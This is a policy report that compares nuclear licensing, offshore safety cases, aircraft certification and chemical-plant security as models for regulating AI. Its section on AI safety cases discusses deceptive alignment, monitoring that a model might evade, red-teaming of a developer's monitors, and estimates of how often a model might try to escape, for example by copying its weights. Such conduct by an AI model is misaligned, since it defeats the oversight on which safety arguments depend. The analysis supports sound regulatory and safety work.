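In the 2024 ADVANCE Act, Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to regulate efficiently and without unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear energy, and set a 25-month limit for decisions on certain new reactors at existing sites. Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), which called for a final decision within 18 months on any new reactor and within a year on the continued operation of an existing one.

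The NRC charges applicants by the hour. To enforce its deadlines, the order directed the agency to cap the total it charges, so a slow review would cost the agency money. The applicant would still have to wait for an answer. Under OpenAI's proposed deadline for CAISI, a late review would instead free the company to release its model.

The order also gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations. Power Magazine's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* reports that the agency normally completes three to six rules a year and takes five to seven years to finish each one. By May 2026 it had 33 in progress. The deadline passed in November. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, had already told Murphy (2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*) that the work would continue well into 2027.

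Several changes are finished or close to it:

- In March the NRC adopted a licensing route for all types of reactor, 21 months before Congress's deadline.
- A recent NRC rule lets applicants build on earlier approvals of demonstration reactors by the Energy Department or the Department of War.
- Contested hearings will start before staff finish their review, and most should end within about a year, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).
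- The advisory committee will concentrate on new designs and significant safety issues unless serious objections delay the rule, as Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) explains. The 1957 requirement to review each application may limit how much the committee can skip.

The best test so far is TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming. The NRC accepted the application in May 2024 and planned a 27-month review. Staff finished in 18 months, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues construction permit for first Natrium plant*. The safety review was 11% under budget, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *NRC Issues Construction Permit for TerraPower’s Natrium Advanced Reactor*.

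The NRC granted the construction permit in March 2026, two years after TerraPower submitted its application and 22 months after the agency accepted it. TerraPower still needs an operating licence, the second of two steps. The executive order doesn't fully explain the speed, because the review was already a year old when Trump signed it. American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* mentions years of preparatory work before the application. An NRC official also credits AI tools with shortening reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*).

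Nobody can yet tell how the changes have affected safety. *Nuclear Power*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the NRC had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. The ADVANCE Act had given the NRC new powers to hire and pay people, but it had used only one of them, to give 18 employees bonuses totalling $335,000.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter in which two senior Democrats asked whether the NRC had studied the combined effect of all its changes. They were especially concerned about a plan to replace the rule that radiation doses must be "as low as reasonably achievable" with fixed thresholds. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, argues that sending rules to the White House for approval has compromised the NRC's independence. Nieh rejects that, telling Murphy, "we will not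 issue a decision if it’s not safe".

### Why American reactors became so expensive

The White House blames the NRC for the decline in new reactors. Its order contrasts the 133 completed reactors that the government authorised between 1954 and 1978 with the two authorised since then that have entered commercial operation. It accuses the agency of guarding against remote risks while ignoring the harm from other energy sources, such as air pollution. The criticism has some merit. After Three Mile Island, companies had to change half-built plants when interest rates were high. Regulators also have a reason to be cautious, because they get blamed for accidents but seldom for plants that are never built.

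The dates fit the argument less well. Utilities had begun cancelling orders in the mid-1970s, before the accident, as growth in electricity demand slowed. By 2018 the NRC had issued combined licences for 14 reactors, of which only the two at Vogtle are running. Two others, in South Carolina, had the same design and received their licences within weeks of Vogtle's. Their owners abandoned them in 2017 after spending nearly $10 billion.

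Construction of those four reactors began before their design was complete, some prefabricated parts were faulty, and the supplier, Westinghouse, went bankrupt. In 2020, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that "soft" costs, such as supervising labour, caused more than half of the increase in American reactor construction costs between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules explained only part of the later rise in the cost of containment buildings. South Korea also licenses its reactors and has built them for much less.

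Review has made reactors safer, but it is hard to measure by how much. No member of the American public is known to have died from radiation released by a commercial reactor. At Three Mile Island, the containment building, a standard requirement of American licensing, kept most of the radioactive material inside. Chernobyl had no comparable structure. But good engineers might have built containment without a licensing law, and two approved plants still had partial meltdowns.

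On balance, licensing time and fees account for little of the cost of American reactors. Safety requirements account for more, particularly those that changed during construction, but poor management and lost experience probably mattered most for the recent plants. This view would be stronger if TerraPower got its operating licence quickly and its plant still cost twice its budget, and weaker if a series of reactors were built cheaply under the new rules.

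### Where the comparison with AI fails

Belfield sees the physical scale of AI training as its main similarity to nuclear reactors. Many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, fewer than make most controlled nuclear equipment, so governments could find and supervise large projects. The similarity is much weaker when a reviewer has to judge whether a project is safe.

Reactor physics is understood well enough that engineers can calculate how hot the fuel will get if a pump stops, test the materials, and estimate how often the pump will fail. There is no similar way to predict from an AI model's design whether it will deceive its developer or find flaws in banking software, so someone reviewing a training plan has much less to check than someone reviewing a reactor design. Mitch and colleagues add that AI lacked the record of serious harm that guides regulation in other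 fields. The intrusions of 2026 provide some evidence of harm, but it was much smaller than the harm from a reactor accident.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is writing a scale threshold for small reactors. Its proposed rule would simplify licensing for designs with no more than ten tonnes of fuel and a radiation dose of no more than one rem at the site's boundary, which is less than the average American receives in two years. The fuel limit resembles a training-compute threshold, but AI has no equivalent of the dose limit, which relies on a calculation of possible harm that officials can check before anyone builds the reactor.

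Reactor designs also change slowly enough for a certificate to last 15 years. If AI training runs kept growing fourfold a year, the largest would become about 23 times bigger during the 27 months that the NRC first allowed for reviewing TerraPower's application. An AI regulator working at that pace would be approving models that were already obsolete.

Two-step licensing depends on a safe interval between the steps. A finished reactor can't melt down without fuel, so the NRC can make its final decision while the plant stands idle. An AI model has no such interval, because its developer can start using it internally, or someone can steal it, before training ends. A second approval would have to come before internal use, perhaps in the middle of training, and the developer would need strong security from the first day.

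## Safety cases for offshore oil and gas

In British waters, a company can't run an oil or gas platform until a regulator has accepted its safety case, a written argument that the platform is safe. A fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988 and led the government to require safety cases offshore. Britain's nuclear industry was already using them, and large chemical plants on land already had to write something similar.

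### From checking rules to judging an argument

Piper Alpha was a platform in the North Sea, north-east of Aberdeen. As far as investigators could tell, the day shift on 6 July 1988 took a safety valve off a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate that couldn't hold back gas. The night shift didn't know the valve was missing and started the pump when its backup failed. The leaking gas exploded. Neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil into the shared pipeline, which fed the fire, and then the gas pipelines burst.

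Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, found serious failures of management. In a speech 25 years later, reported in Drilling Contractor's *Drilling Ahead*, he said that there was no procedure for handing over between shifts, training was poor, and staff often ignored the permit system meant to tell them which equipment was out of use. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before the fire and missed these problems. Inspectors mainly checked whether equipment complied with detailed regulations, so they could pass a platform whose staff didn't know which pumps were safe to start.

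The government accepted all 106 recommendations in Cullen's report of November 1990, according to Barrell (1992). Operators would have to make their own case for safety. Enforcement moved from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety. The US Congress had similarly separated promotion from regulation for nuclear power in 1974.

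### What the operator has to show

According to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), a safety case must demonstrate that the company has adequate systems for managing health and safety and has reduced the risk to people from major accidents to the lowest level that is reasonably practicable. To show this, the company identifies what could cause a major accident, estimates how likely and how bad each one would be, describes the equipment and procedures that would prevent or limit it, and explains why it shouldn't have to do more.

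The "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) standard is stricter than an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under British case law, a company has to adopt a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Suppose a fire wall would prevent one expected death over the 20 years a platform has left to run, and officials value preventing a death at £2 million. A company that only compared costs and benefits would reject a £3 million wall. ALARP would require the wall, because £3 million isn't grossly disproportionate to £2 million, but the company could refuse to spend £200 million. The law doesn't fix the ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, so companies and inspectors argue about cases in between.

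The operator writes the safety case for a fixed platform, and the owner writes it for a mobile drilling rig. Originally, HSE alone decided whether to accept a case. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015), HSE and the responsible government minister decide jointly. The company must review the whole case at least every five years. It can make small revisions itself, but the regulator must accept a material change before it takes effect.

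A company that departs from the procedures in its accepted safety case breaks the law. California's SB 53 also legally binds a company to its own plan, but no official first assesses whether the plan is good enough.

### What HSE's reviewers changed

Companies submitted 216 safety cases for existing installations by the November 1993 deadline. HSE then had two years to assess them before it became illegal to operate without an accepted case. When assessors found a problem, they usually discussed it informally and then sent a written note, graded by severity. By March 1995 they had sent 13 notes about problems that the company had to fix before acceptance, and 575 about problems that might prevent acceptance.

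In a sample of cases, about 10% of the notes led to real improvements in equipment or management, and the rest led only to clearer explanations or extra information. If the sample was typical, those 588 serious notes produced about 60 improvements. One company replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform, and another promised to protect the route to the lifeboats from heat. The owner of a drilling rig withdrew its safety case after HSE questioned whether the risks were tolerable, and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain.

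HSE had not finally refused any case by then. It argued that its review might have had a larger effect before companies submitted their cases, because they knew assessors would examine their work. That is plausible, and some managers told researchers the same, but nobody could measure the effect.

The safety cases, including the safety improvements, had cost the industry between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. Many managers found the process too bureaucratic, and one complained of having to write separate cases for identical installations. The cases also meant less to the workforce than the reformers had hoped. In a survey of 1,102 offshore workers, more than a fifth thought that HSE wrote them.

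### How far safety improved

The best early figures come from 13 installations whose safety cases estimated risk before and after planned improvements. Across all 13, the companies expected deaths to fall from four a year to 1.19, or by about 70%. On one platform from 1978, each worker's yearly risk of death was expected to fall from 3.9 in 1,000 to 0.83 in 1,000. HSE normally treats 1 in 1,000 as the most that workers should face.

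These were predictions by the companies' own staff and contractors. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the fall, and their owners were rebuilding them partly for commercial reasons. Companies had also started improving safety before the regulations existed. Of 21 companies surveyed, nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, while ten of the others mainly credited Cullen's report.

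Recorded offshore deaths fell. Woolfson's *Safety on North Sea oil platforms is being hampered by free market philosophy* counted 400 deaths over 25 years, or about nine a year excluding Piper Alpha. Oil and Gas Advancement, a trade publication, reports eight in the ten years to 2014/15. The two counts may not be comparable, since HSE's figures leave out helicopter crashes, one of which killed 16 people in 2009.

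Safety cases are mainly meant to prevent disasters. Britain has not had another on the scale of Piper Alpha since 1988, but such disasters are so rare that this is weak evidence that safety cases work. If one happened every 25 years on average, there would still be about a one-in-five chance of going 38 years without one.

Gas leaks are more frequent and could give better evidence, but the national database began only in October 1992, on Cullen's recommendation, so there is no comparable record from before the reforms. HSE now publishes details of every reported leak in its *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report* (2026), whereas California keeps AI incident reports confidential. *Health & Safety Insight 2025* (2025), from the industry trade body OEUK, reports that 2024 was the fifth year in a row without a major leak.

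An accepted safety case doesn't guarantee that a company maintains its equipment. According to the training company Astutis, HSE rated 30% of the topics it examined in offshore inspections in 2024 as poor or worse, and maintenance was among the weakest areas.

International comparison supports making operators responsible for managing their own risks more than it supports the safety case itself. Between 2004 and 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, and Weaver notes that a presidential commission thought regulation was the most likely reason. But European waters include Norway's, and Norway sets safety goals without requiring an accepted safety case. Safety cases probably made British platforms safer, though the evidence doesn't show by how much.

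### The Nimrod case that nobody checked

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), an independent inquiry for the government, examined the aircraft's safety case. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up the safety case with a Ministry of Defence project team, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

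The likely cause was fuel reaching a very hot pipe. A competent safety case should have identified that danger, but BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the one that probably destroyed the aircraft. BAE did not tell the ministry how much was unfinished. The ministry's team then judged the remaining hazards tolerable without proper analysis, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading BAE's reports.

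Everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. According to the inquiry's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, this assumption turned the safety case into a "tickbox" exercise. If the reviewers had asked for a list of unresolved hazards, they would have seen that the case was incomplete.

The government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations. It set up an independent authority for military airworthiness, made named people responsible for safety, and changed how the armed forces write safety cases. In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) criticised cases that were too long, were written by outside contractors with little input from operators, and went unused afterwards. He had recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that authors would look for dangers instead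 of assuming safety.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has a similar objection to safety cases in general. She argues that someone whose job is to show that a system is safe will tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. She would have engineers try to show that it is dangerous instead. A regulator could apply her idea by having one team write the strongest case against a system before another team decides whether to accept it.

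### Walruses in the Gulf of Mexico

The United States required offshore oil companies to have an approved spill response plan, but not a safety case. BP's *Regional Oil Spill Response Plan* (2009) covered its operations in the Gulf of Mexico. In April 2010, a well that the Deepwater Horizon rig was drilling for BP blew out. The explosion killed 11 workers, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped over the next 87 days.

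After the accident, PEER, a group that supports public employees who raise environmental concerns, drew attention to the plan's errors, such as listing walruses, sea lions and seals among the region's sensitive wildlife. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Remember the Gulf Walrus! One Big Lesson from the BP Oil Spill* adds that the plan didn't explain what to do if the blowout preventer, the device meant to seal the well, failed.

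Other oil companies were similarly careless. Oil Change International, a campaign group, cites a Washington Post report that one small Texas contractor wrote five oil companies' plans. Four of the plans mentioned walruses, and three gave a phone number for a scientist who had died in 2005.

The more dangerous error was the claim in BP's clean-up plan that ships could recover nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day, about ten times the average flow from the well. By the government's estimate, ships skimmed up only about 3% of the oil. A reviewer could have discovered the problem beforehand by asking for a realistic exercise in deep water. BP also had no tested way to stop a deepwater blowout except by drilling a relief well, which takes months, according to an account of the response published by IADC, the drilling contractors' association.

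The Minerals Management Service, which reviewed these plans, was badly placed to question them because it also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the revenue. The Center for Public Integrity's *Eight years after Deepwater Horizon, is another disaster waiting to happen* reports fewer than 60 inspectors for more than 3,000 offshore facilities. A U.S. House of Representatives hearing later established that the Department of Homeland Security, which the public expected to lead the response to a disaster, had no part in reviewing the plans.

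By October 2011, the government had split up the agency, separating leasing, safety and revenue. Companies seeking to drill now had to plan for a worst-case blowout, and officials made their own environmental assessment of each site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BP wins OK for exploration plan in Gulf of Mexico* (2011). The industry complained that approvals had become too slow.

In January 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, a presidential commission, recommended safety cases for very deep wells and other high-risk areas. US regulators instead required companies to have a safety management system, a rule the industry had resisted for years, and later added outside audits. They did not adopt the British requirement that a regulator accept each company's safety case.

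### Arguing that an AI model is safe

Frontier developers have begun to mention safety cases in their plans, but most published examples are sketches of arguments a company might make. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) tries to improve on these sketches with methods from older safety-critical industries. Its case study covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during testing while pursuing different goals.

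In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues identified four arguments that a developer could use, alone or in combination.

| Argument | What the developer would have to show | Evidence that is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model can't cause a catastrophe, even when experts try to make it | Proof that the tests drew out everything the model can do |
| Control | Monitoring and restrictions would stop the model if it tried | Proof that they would work against a model that knows how to evade them |
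| Trustworthiness | The model could cause a catastrophe but won't try | A reliable way to distinguish good motives from good behaviour under observation |
| Deference | A trustworthy AI adviser judges the system safe | The same proof of trustworthiness, this time for the adviser |

Inability is the easiest argument to test, but it stops working as models improve. Anthropic could hardly have argued that Mythos was incapable of cyberattacks. Developers of the strongest models will therefore increasingly need to rely on arguments about control or trustworthiness.

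Suppose a developer wants to use a new model to write code inside the company, and argues that its controls are adequate. It would have to establish four claims:

1. The model could do serious harm only in certain ways, such as copying its own weights or breaking into another company's systems.
2. Monitoring would detect any such attempt.
3. Staff or automatic systems could stop the attempt in time.
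4. Conditions in real use match the conditions in the tests.

A developer can test the second claim by having people attack its monitoring, as METR did at Anthropic. METR found vulnerabilities, so developers can't assume their monitoring works. The other claims can fail for ordinary reasons. In Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, for example, an internet connection was left open by mistake. A safety case that assumed there was no connection would have been wrong, however carefully the company had analysed the model.

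Failure rates are harder to estimate for an AI model than for an oil platform, where engineers have records of how often valves and pipes fail. If a developer watches a model do 10,000 tasks and sees no attempt to escape, it can say with 95% confidence that the true rate of attempts is below about 3 in 10,000. A model that does ten million tasks a day could still make up to 3,000 attempts a day. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested, which a deceptively aligned model would not do.

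A developer could still apply part of ALARP without a reliable estimate of the total risk. It could list the safeguards it considered and explain why it rejected any of them, and a reviewer could challenge the explanation. But officials would have to set a maximum tolerable risk that applied regardless of the cost of meeting it. Otherwise, a company could describe an extremely dangerous model as safe as practicable.

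The EU's model reports come closest to a compulsory AI safety case, but a developer can release a model without the AI Office accepting its report. A government that required acceptance, as Britain does for offshore installations, would also need to define which changes are material and so need acceptance again. An offshore operator may go years without a material change, while an AI developer might give a model new tools, retrain it or loosen its restrictions several times in a month. Any of these changes could undermine the original safety argument, and a regulator that had to accept each one first would need to decide within days.

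## Aircraft certification delegated to manufacturers

An American aircraft manufacturer has to convince the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that its design is safe, much as a British offshore operator has to convince government inspectors that its platform is safe. But the manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking on the FAA's behalf. Commercial flying became extremely safe under this system. The FAA also used it to approve the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

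### From application to type certificate

An airliner can't carry passengers until the FAA has approved its design by issuing a type certificate.

1. The company applies, and the FAA settles the "certification basis", the set of safety rules that the design must meet.
2. The company writes certification plans, which explain how it will show that each system meets the rules, whether by calculation, laboratory test or flight test.
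3. If the design raises an unusual question, the two sides record their positions in an issue paper. They must close every issue paper before the FAA can approve the design.
4. The company carries out the analyses and tests, and FAA pilots join some of the flights.
5. The FAA issues the certificate.

Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate. Boeing applied for the 737 MAX in June 2012 and received its type certificate in March 2017, after 91 certification plans and 88 issue papers.

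The company also has to work out what would happen if each system failed and propose a severity rating, which determines how much protection the system needs. A failure rated "hazardous" must have a probability below about one in ten million per hour of flight. For a "catastrophic" failure, the limit is one in a billion, and no single broken part may be able to cause it.

### Why the FAA delegates

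Federal law lets the FAA authorise qualified private individuals to examine and test designs on its behalf. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a study by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, notes that most aviation authorities delegate this way because it gives them access to expertise. The people who best understand a new flight computer usually work for the company building it.

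The FAA also delegates because of the volume of work. Boeing's delegation unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. That office covered five Boeing aircraft programmes, with two technical staff assigned to each.

The FAA once appointed individual engineers at Boeing to act on its behalf, and they dealt directly with FAA staff. Since 2009 Boeing has run its own unit for this work, whose delegates it calls authorized representatives. The FAA initially delegated about 40% of the 737 MAX's certification plans to this unit. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 plans, or 87%.

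### How MCAS grew

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot, by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed in unusual manoeuvres and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing let MCAS act at those speeds too and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

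MCAS used one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down, and could do so again after the pilots corrected it. Boeing had built a safer version for an Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors, acted only once per activation, and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the controls.

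Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a mistaken activation of MCAS within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so the stabiliser would move about 1.1 degrees in that time, which a pilot should be able to overcome. After ten seconds it would have moved the full 2.5 degrees. The joint review found no studies supporting the FAA guidance behind the four-second figure, and cited research in which airline pilots took much longer to respond.

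Boeing's probability calculation was also generous. Boeing rated an MCAS failure as hazardous, and met the one-in-ten-million limit partly by counting a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres:

10^-4 × 10^-3 = 10^-7

That discount allowed MCAS itself to fail once in 10,000 hours. The joint review noted that this approach was not standard. Both crashes began minutes after take-off, in ordinary flight.

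### What Boeing told the FAA

The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after reviewing an estimated 600,000 pages of records.

| Date | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator takes more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and calls the result "catastrophic" | The committee found no evidence that Boeing shared this |
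| June 2013 | Staff plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, to avoid "greater certification and training impact". A delegate agrees | MCAS does not become a focus of the review |
| 30 March 2016 | Managers approve the more powerful MCAS. About three hours later, Boeing asks to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | The official who agrees doesn't know about the redesign |
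| June 2016 | A delegate asks what MCAS would do with a faulty sensor. A colleague wrongly answers that it would shut down | The delegate doesn't pass on the concern |
| December 2016 and January 2017 | Boeing has submitted two safety analyses that cover MCAS | The FAA had kept both for its own approval, but now delegates the final approval to Boeing |

Boeing denies that it hid the redesign. It told the House committee that it had informed the FAA and foreign regulators "on numerous occasions" that MCAS now worked at low speeds, and that FAA staff had seen the expanded version during flight tests. It also said no rule required it to share the simulator result. The committee accepts that some communications mentioned the new operating range.

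But the joint review found that Boeing never updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed role. Information about MCAS was scattered across several documents and went to separate groups of officials. Some FAA officials probably heard about the change but didn't learn enough to see the danger. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that set pilot training. A jury acquitted one of them in 2022, and prosecutors never charged the other.

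### Two crashes of an aircraft that met the rules

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA sent pilots emergency instructions nine days later but let the MAX keep flying. That December, it estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019, another false reading brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had done so.

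An FAA draft report written between the crashes found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency about MCAS, but no "noncompliances". If that was right, an aircraft with a lethal flaw had met every rule. The House committee concluded that the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed. Christopher Hart, who chaired the joint review, made the milder point that rules can't anticipate every way complex systems interact.

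### Reviewers on the company's payroll

At least four of Boeing's delegates knew about the ten-second simulator result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegates who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Boeing's contract with Southwest Airlines promised a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on 191 more, so the discount could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. A delegate who drew attention to MCAS would have put that money at risk.

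Pay is only part of the explanation. Boeing's procedures told delegates to try to settle questions inside the unit before taking them to FAA engineers, so even an honest doubt might never reach the FAA. Reviewers paid by the government had problems too. FAA managers overruled their own specialists on lightning protection for the Boeing 787. In a draft FAA survey from 2020, 49% of the safety staff who responded believed that the agency would not address safety concerns.

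The joint review did not recommend ending delegation. It said that extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the FAA stays involved, and that more FAA involvement would probably have made MCAS safer. That judgement benefits from hindsight, but it is plausible because a Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The licensed private verifiers proposed for AI would at least work for a firm separate from the developer, but they would still need a way to communicate directly with the government.

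### Changes to an approved design

The FAA certified the MAX as a change to an approved design, the 737, which it had first certified in 1967. The MAX was the twelfth derivative. Under the Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer must normally bring the changed parts up to current standards, but it can keep older standards for unaffected parts or where an update would be impractical. Boeing used an exception to leave out a modern alerting system that helps pilots decide which warning to deal with first. The joint review found that the FAA had followed the rule, and that the rule worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their combined effect.

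In August 2017, after the MAX was certified, Boeing discovered that a warning meant to show when the two sensors disagreed didn't work on more than 80% of the aircraft. A delegate accepted a plan to postpone the repair until 2020. By the first crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault without telling the airlines. The FAA later said that its safety rules did not require the warning, but that Boeing had to install a working one because it was part of the approved design.

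The amount of engineering a change takes is a poor guide to whether it needs a new review. Raising MCAS's limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees may have been a modest software edit, but it made the earlier safety analysis unreliable. An AI regulator could list the assumptions an approval depends on and require the developer to come back when one stops being true. If the approval assumed that a coding model had no internet access, connecting it would require a new decision, even if this was easy to do. Someone would still have to notice that an assumption had failed. Boeing's staff discussed false sensor readings at a meeting about MCAS in June 2016 and decided that they didn't need to redesign it.

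### The 2020 law and the missing bolts

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The FAA must now approve individual delegates, and a company that interferes with them can face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA can't delegate decisions about critical design features until it has checked the company's assumptions about how pilots will react.

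These rules closely address what went wrong with MCAS, but they didn't make the delegates fully independent. An expert panel created by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation. Managers could still retaliate through salary and layoff decisions.

By then, the MAX had returned to service with an MCAS that compares both sensors. The FAA's own review (2021) listed reliance on a single sensor first among the safety issues, followed by MCAS's repeated commands.

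In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening flew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in mid-air, though nobody died. Investigators found that Boeing workers had removed the panel during a repair and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. Delegated inspection can't explain this failure, because the FAA had been issuing every MAX's airworthiness certificate itself since 2019. Cabin panelling covered the spot where the bolts belonged, so a government inspector at the end of the production line was no more likely to notice they were missing than a Boeing employee.

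The FAA limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month. It later raised the limit to 47 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

Boeing has also regained the power to issue airworthiness certificates, which it lost in 2019 for the MAX and in 2022 for the 787. The FAA (2025) first returned the power in part, and Boeing and the agency issued certificates in alternating weeks from 29 September 2025. This was a sensible test for leniency, because the FAA's inspectors should have found more faults in their own weeks if Boeing's delegates had been overlooking them. The FAA (2026) announced that the findings had been comparable over eight months, and returned the power in full from 20 July 2026.

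The announcement included no figures. Similar results could also mean that both groups missed the same faults. The power returned to Boeing covers only the last check on each finished aircraft. The FAA never withdrew Boeing's wider delegation, which includes work on new designs, and renewed it in May 2025 for three years.

### The safety record

The strongest argument for delegation is that airliners rarely crash. In his letter introducing the joint review, Hart wrote that fatal airliner crashes worldwide had averaged one for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. At that rate, a person who took one flight a day could expect to fly for about 7,000 years before being in a fatal crash. By then, American airlines had lost one passenger in an accident in more than ten years. In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people, but a flaw in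 the airliner's design did not cause the collision.

The FAA delegated work to manufacturers throughout the years when flying became this safe. In January 2020, after both MAX crashes, a committee appointed by the transportation secretary also supported keeping delegation. So delegation is compatible with very safe flying. It is harder to tell how much delegation contributed, because pilot training, air traffic control and maintenance improved over the same decades.

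Independent accident investigation helped too. After a crash, investigators who don't work for the manufacturer recover the flight recorders and publish the cause, and regulators can order repairs across the fleet. A fault that delegates miss is unlikely to stay secret once it has caused an accident. AI has no comparable system of investigation. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI wrote the technical report itself and chose who would write the independent one.

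## Security plans for chemical plants and risky pathogen research

Reviews of reactors, oil platforms and aircraft mainly address accidents. From 2007 to 2023 the US government also reviewed chemical plants' plans to stop terrorists, and since 2017 it has reviewed some research that could make pathogens more dangerous. Both reviews start when a company or researcher reports that the rules apply to them, and officials have had trouble finding those who should report but don't.

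### One plant's route to an approved plan

In 2006, Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to regulate security at high-risk chemical plants. The department's rules, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), listed 322 chemicals and set a threshold quantity for each. The threshold was 10,000 pounds for butane, which is flammable, and 15 pounds for oxygen difluoride, which a thief could use as a weapon.

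Suppose a plant held 20 pounds of oxygen difluoride. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013) sets out what happened next.

1. The plant reported its chemicals and quantities on an online screening form.
2. Officials estimated how much harm an attack could do. They either released the plant from the programme or put it provisionally in one of four risk tiers, with tier 1 the most dangerous.
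3. The plant assessed its own weak points, and officials gave it a final tier.
4. It wrote a security plan showing how it would meet 18 standards, on matters such as fencing, access, computer security and background checks.
5. If the plan looked adequate on paper, inspectors visited to compare it with the plant.
6. Officials approved the plan or sent it back. They could disapprove it if the company didn't fix the problems.

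Inspectors later checked whether the plant was following its plan. The standards set goals and let the company choose how to meet them. For example, a university that kept dangerous chemicals in one laboratory could control access to that building and leave the rest of the campus open.

By January 2013, about 40,000 sites had submitted the form, and the department had classified 4,400 of them as high-risk. Theft was the main concern at about 90% of the sites with a final tier.

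A plant could keep operating while it waited for approval, so a slow review left its neighbours relying on security that no official had approved. The department could fine a plant for breaking the rules or, as a last resort, order it to close.

### How the queue grew and shrank

The review was very slow at first. According to an internal memo from November 2011, more than four years after the rules came out, the department had not approved a single plan. Reviewers had no guidance on judging plans, so they treated the 18 flexible standards as a checklist. Under an interim process, specialists read each plan one after another, and thousands of plans then went to a single person for a quality check.

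In July 2012 the department switched to teams whose members read a plan at the same time. They returned a faulty plan as soon as they found a problem, and an inspector went to help the plant fix it. They also stopped insisting that a plan be perfect before the first inspection. Even so, they approved only 18 plans by December. Officials hoped to reach 30 to 40 a month, and GAO worked out what that meant for the 3,120 plans they had not started:

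3,120 ÷ 40 = 78 months, and 3,120 ÷ 30 = 104 months

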